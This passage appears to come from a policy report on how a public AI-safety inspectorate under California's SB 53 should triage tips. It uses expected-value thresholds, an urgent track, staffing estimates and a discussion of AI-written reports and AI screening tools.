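Finally, a missed case could do much more damage. The Global Fund's investigators may deal with thefts of a few hundred thousand dollars, whereas SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophic incidents involving more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An office that screens tips strictly to keep its substantiation rate high would be taking a much larger risk with AI than with fraud.

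### When a report is worth investigating

An inspectorate can use a simple rule to weigh the chance that a report is true against what is at stake. Suppose a report has probability *p* of being true, and the wrongdoing it describes will cause harm *H* unless somebody stops it. An investigation costs *C* and, if the report is true, has a chance *q* of preventing the harm.

- If the office dismisses the report, its expected loss is *p* × *H*.
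- If the office investigates, it pays *C* and still suffers the harm when the report is true and the investigation fails, so its expected loss is *C* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *H*.

Investigating is better when the second loss is smaller than the first, which simplifies to *p* × *q* × *H* > *C*. Since *q* × *H* is the harm the office can expect to avoid if the report is true, the office should investigate when that harm, multiplied by the probability that the report is true, exceeds the cost of investigating.

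Suppose an investigator costs $240,000 a year, including overheads, and handles six cases in that time. Each investigation then costs $40,000. The table shows how likely a report must be to hold up before investigating it is worth the cost, assuming that an investigation would prevent or recover the whole loss (*q* = 1). The first two sums in the table come from cases at the UN and the Global Fund.

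| Allegation | Harm avoided | Investigate if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed rent subsidy | $7,128 | never, on money alone |
| Stolen malaria medicine | $237,000 | 17% |
| AI catastrophe | $1 billion | 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000 |

The rule also shows when anonymity matters. Suppose an assessor would give a report about stolen medicine a 25% chance of being true if it were signed, but halves the odds because it is anonymous. The probability falls to 14%, which is below the threshold, so the report fails. Halving the odds for a report about an AI catastrophe lowers its probability from 2% to about 1%, which is still 250 times its threshold. Doubts about anonymous reporters should therefore affect decisions on small and medium-sized cases, but hardly ever on the largest.

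One objection is that a threshold of 1 in 25,000 is far too low, because almost any letter that mentions catastrophe would pass and anybody could get a rival investigated by exaggerating. Two measures would partly address this. The inspectorate should estimate the harm itself from the facts alleged, such as the number of chips and the type of model, rather than use the letter writer's estimate. It should also count the damage to an innocent company as part of the cost of an inspection. If an inspection would expose secrets or delay work worth $10 million, the threshold rises from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 100.

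The third answer is that staff are limited. When an office has more files that pass the rule than people to work on them, it should take those with the highest expected benefit for the staff time they need. Suppose one investigator is free and two files are waiting, one with a 50% chance of preventing a $200,000 theft and the other with a 1% chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster. The expected benefits are $100,000 and $10 million, so the investigator should take the second file, though an office with a target for its substantiation rate would choose the first.

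A cheap check before the full investigation makes the rule more practical. If a report has a 2% chance of being true and $10 million is at stake, a full investigation costs $40,000 and avoids an expected $200,000 of harm. Comparing the alleged dates with power records takes a day and costs about $1,100. If this check passes 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones, about 12 in 100 such reports would go on to a full investigation, and about one in six of those would be true. The expected cost per report would fall to about $5,700, while the expected harm avoided would fall only to $180,000.

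With $1 billion at stake, a single negative check does not justify dismissing a tip. It lowers the probability from 2% to about 0.2%, which is still far above the threshold. The inspectorate should then try a different check, such as asking the reporter a question through a secure inbox.

### An urgent track

The value of an investigation also depends on when it starts. In the example of the 90-day training run reported on its 30th day, the report has a 2% chance of being true and $1 billion is at stake. Assume that the harm the inspectorate can still avoid falls evenly from the day of the report to zero at the end of the run. If triage takes 50 days, 10 of the remaining 60 days are left and the expected harm avoided is about $3 million. If triage takes three days, it is $19 million. The 47-day difference therefore adds about $16 million in expected harm.

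The harm might not be spread evenly over time. If most of it would come after the company releases the model, the inspectorate could still prevent most of it by acting on day 80, but if the danger is that somebody will copy the finished model, it may be too late as soon as the run ends.

Moving a few reports to the front of the queue delays the others very little, because most of OLAF's 58 days is waiting time. If 5% of files took three days instead of 58 and required the same amount of work, the other 95% would take about 61 days on average. A report could qualify for the front of the queue if the harm might grow substantially within two months and the report contains at least one fact that somebody can check immediately.

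Fast triage only helps if something happens at the end of it. Investigations take about a year at the UN's oversight office and longer at the Global Fund. An inspectorate would need to act before it had a finding, and the same rule shows how sure it must be. Suppose that 95% of the $1 billion in harm is still avoidable after three days of triage:

- An order to preserve the logs might cost the company $50,000, so a probability of about 0.005% would justify it.
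- A three-day pause on a large computing cluster might cost $15 million, so it would need a probability of about 1.6%.
- Punishing the company would still require a finding that the breach more probably happened than not.

The costs are invented, but most changes to them would not change the order. A planner could use it to let the urgent team preserve evidence on its own authority and reserve the decision to pause for more senior people. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make it harder for one state to use a planted tip against another, but approval would have to come within hours.

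Some of these powers may soon exist at state level. In November 2026 California's governor published recommendations that would expand incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California still has to decide, among other design choices, how to triage information about AI incidents as it carries out SB 53.

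The urgent track also sets a minimum size for the office. If 5% of registered reports were urgent, there would be about five a year in the low case and 95 in the high case, or roughly two a week. Because they could arrive at any time, someone would have to be on duty around the clock, which takes five people if each works 220 eight-hour days a year. In the low case, that is more than the three people needed for ordinary triage. A small inspectorate could share the duty rota with the staff who receive incident reports from companies.

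### Reports written with AI, and AI tools for triage

AI may already be increasing the number of complaints to public bodies. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who looks into poor administration by EU institutions, rose 54%, from 2,264 in 2024 to 3,490 in 2025. The European Ombudsman (2026) believes this is partly because AI tools suggest the office to people who want help with the EU administration. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the office's team of about 75 is under pressure, and that the office has discussed the effect of generative AI with OLAF and other EU bodies.

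The Ombudsman opened only 19% more inquiries, up from 415 to 492. That is 77 more inquiries for 1,226 more complaints, or about one for every 16 extra complaints, compared with roughly one for every five or six complaints in 2024. Most of the extra complaints probably didn't warrant an inquiry, though the office may also have lacked the staff to open more.

This is evidence that chatbots send people to an office, but it doesn't show how many of the complaints AI wrote. There appear to be no published counts of AI-written reports to any of the bodies discussed here. In the high case, a similar surge would raise the number of messages the inspectorate receives from the public from 4,000 to 6,160. The inspectorate would need two more screeners to handle the extra 2,160. It would also need about 13 more assessors if the extra messages passed the first screening as often as other reports, or about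 six if only one in eight passed, as with the extra reports to EPPO in 2024.

AI-written reports could do more harm by making the signals that triage relies on less reliable. Dates, names and invoice numbers currently count in a report's favour, partly because an idle complainer seldom supplies them. With AI, anyone can now produce a detailed, fluent allegation in a minute. An assessor should therefore give little credit for detail alone and more for a detail that proves correct, such as the name of a computing cluster that outsiders wouldn't know. AI could also help honest reporters, for example by translating an engineer's letter or removing phrases that a colleague might recognise.

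There is just as little evidence on AI tools for sorting reports. The Global Fund's investigators reported efficiency gains from their tool, but triage did not get faster.

In the staffing table's high case, first screening takes 7 of the 105 staff, so a tool that did all of it perfectly would save 7 posts. Assessment takes 44, so tools that searched logs, matched duplicate reports or drafted questions to the reporter could save more, though they wouldn't shorten the wait for a company to hand over its records.

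An office could easily test a screening tool on old files whose outcomes it knows, and count how many confirmed cases the tool would have dismissed. A new inspectorate wouldn't have such files for several years. It would also face a conflict of interest that a health fund doesn't, because the best tools come from the companies it would inspect. If it used one company's model to sort reports about that company, it would need to run the model on its own computers so that the company couldn't read the reports. It would also need people to read a random sample of the reports the model rejected.
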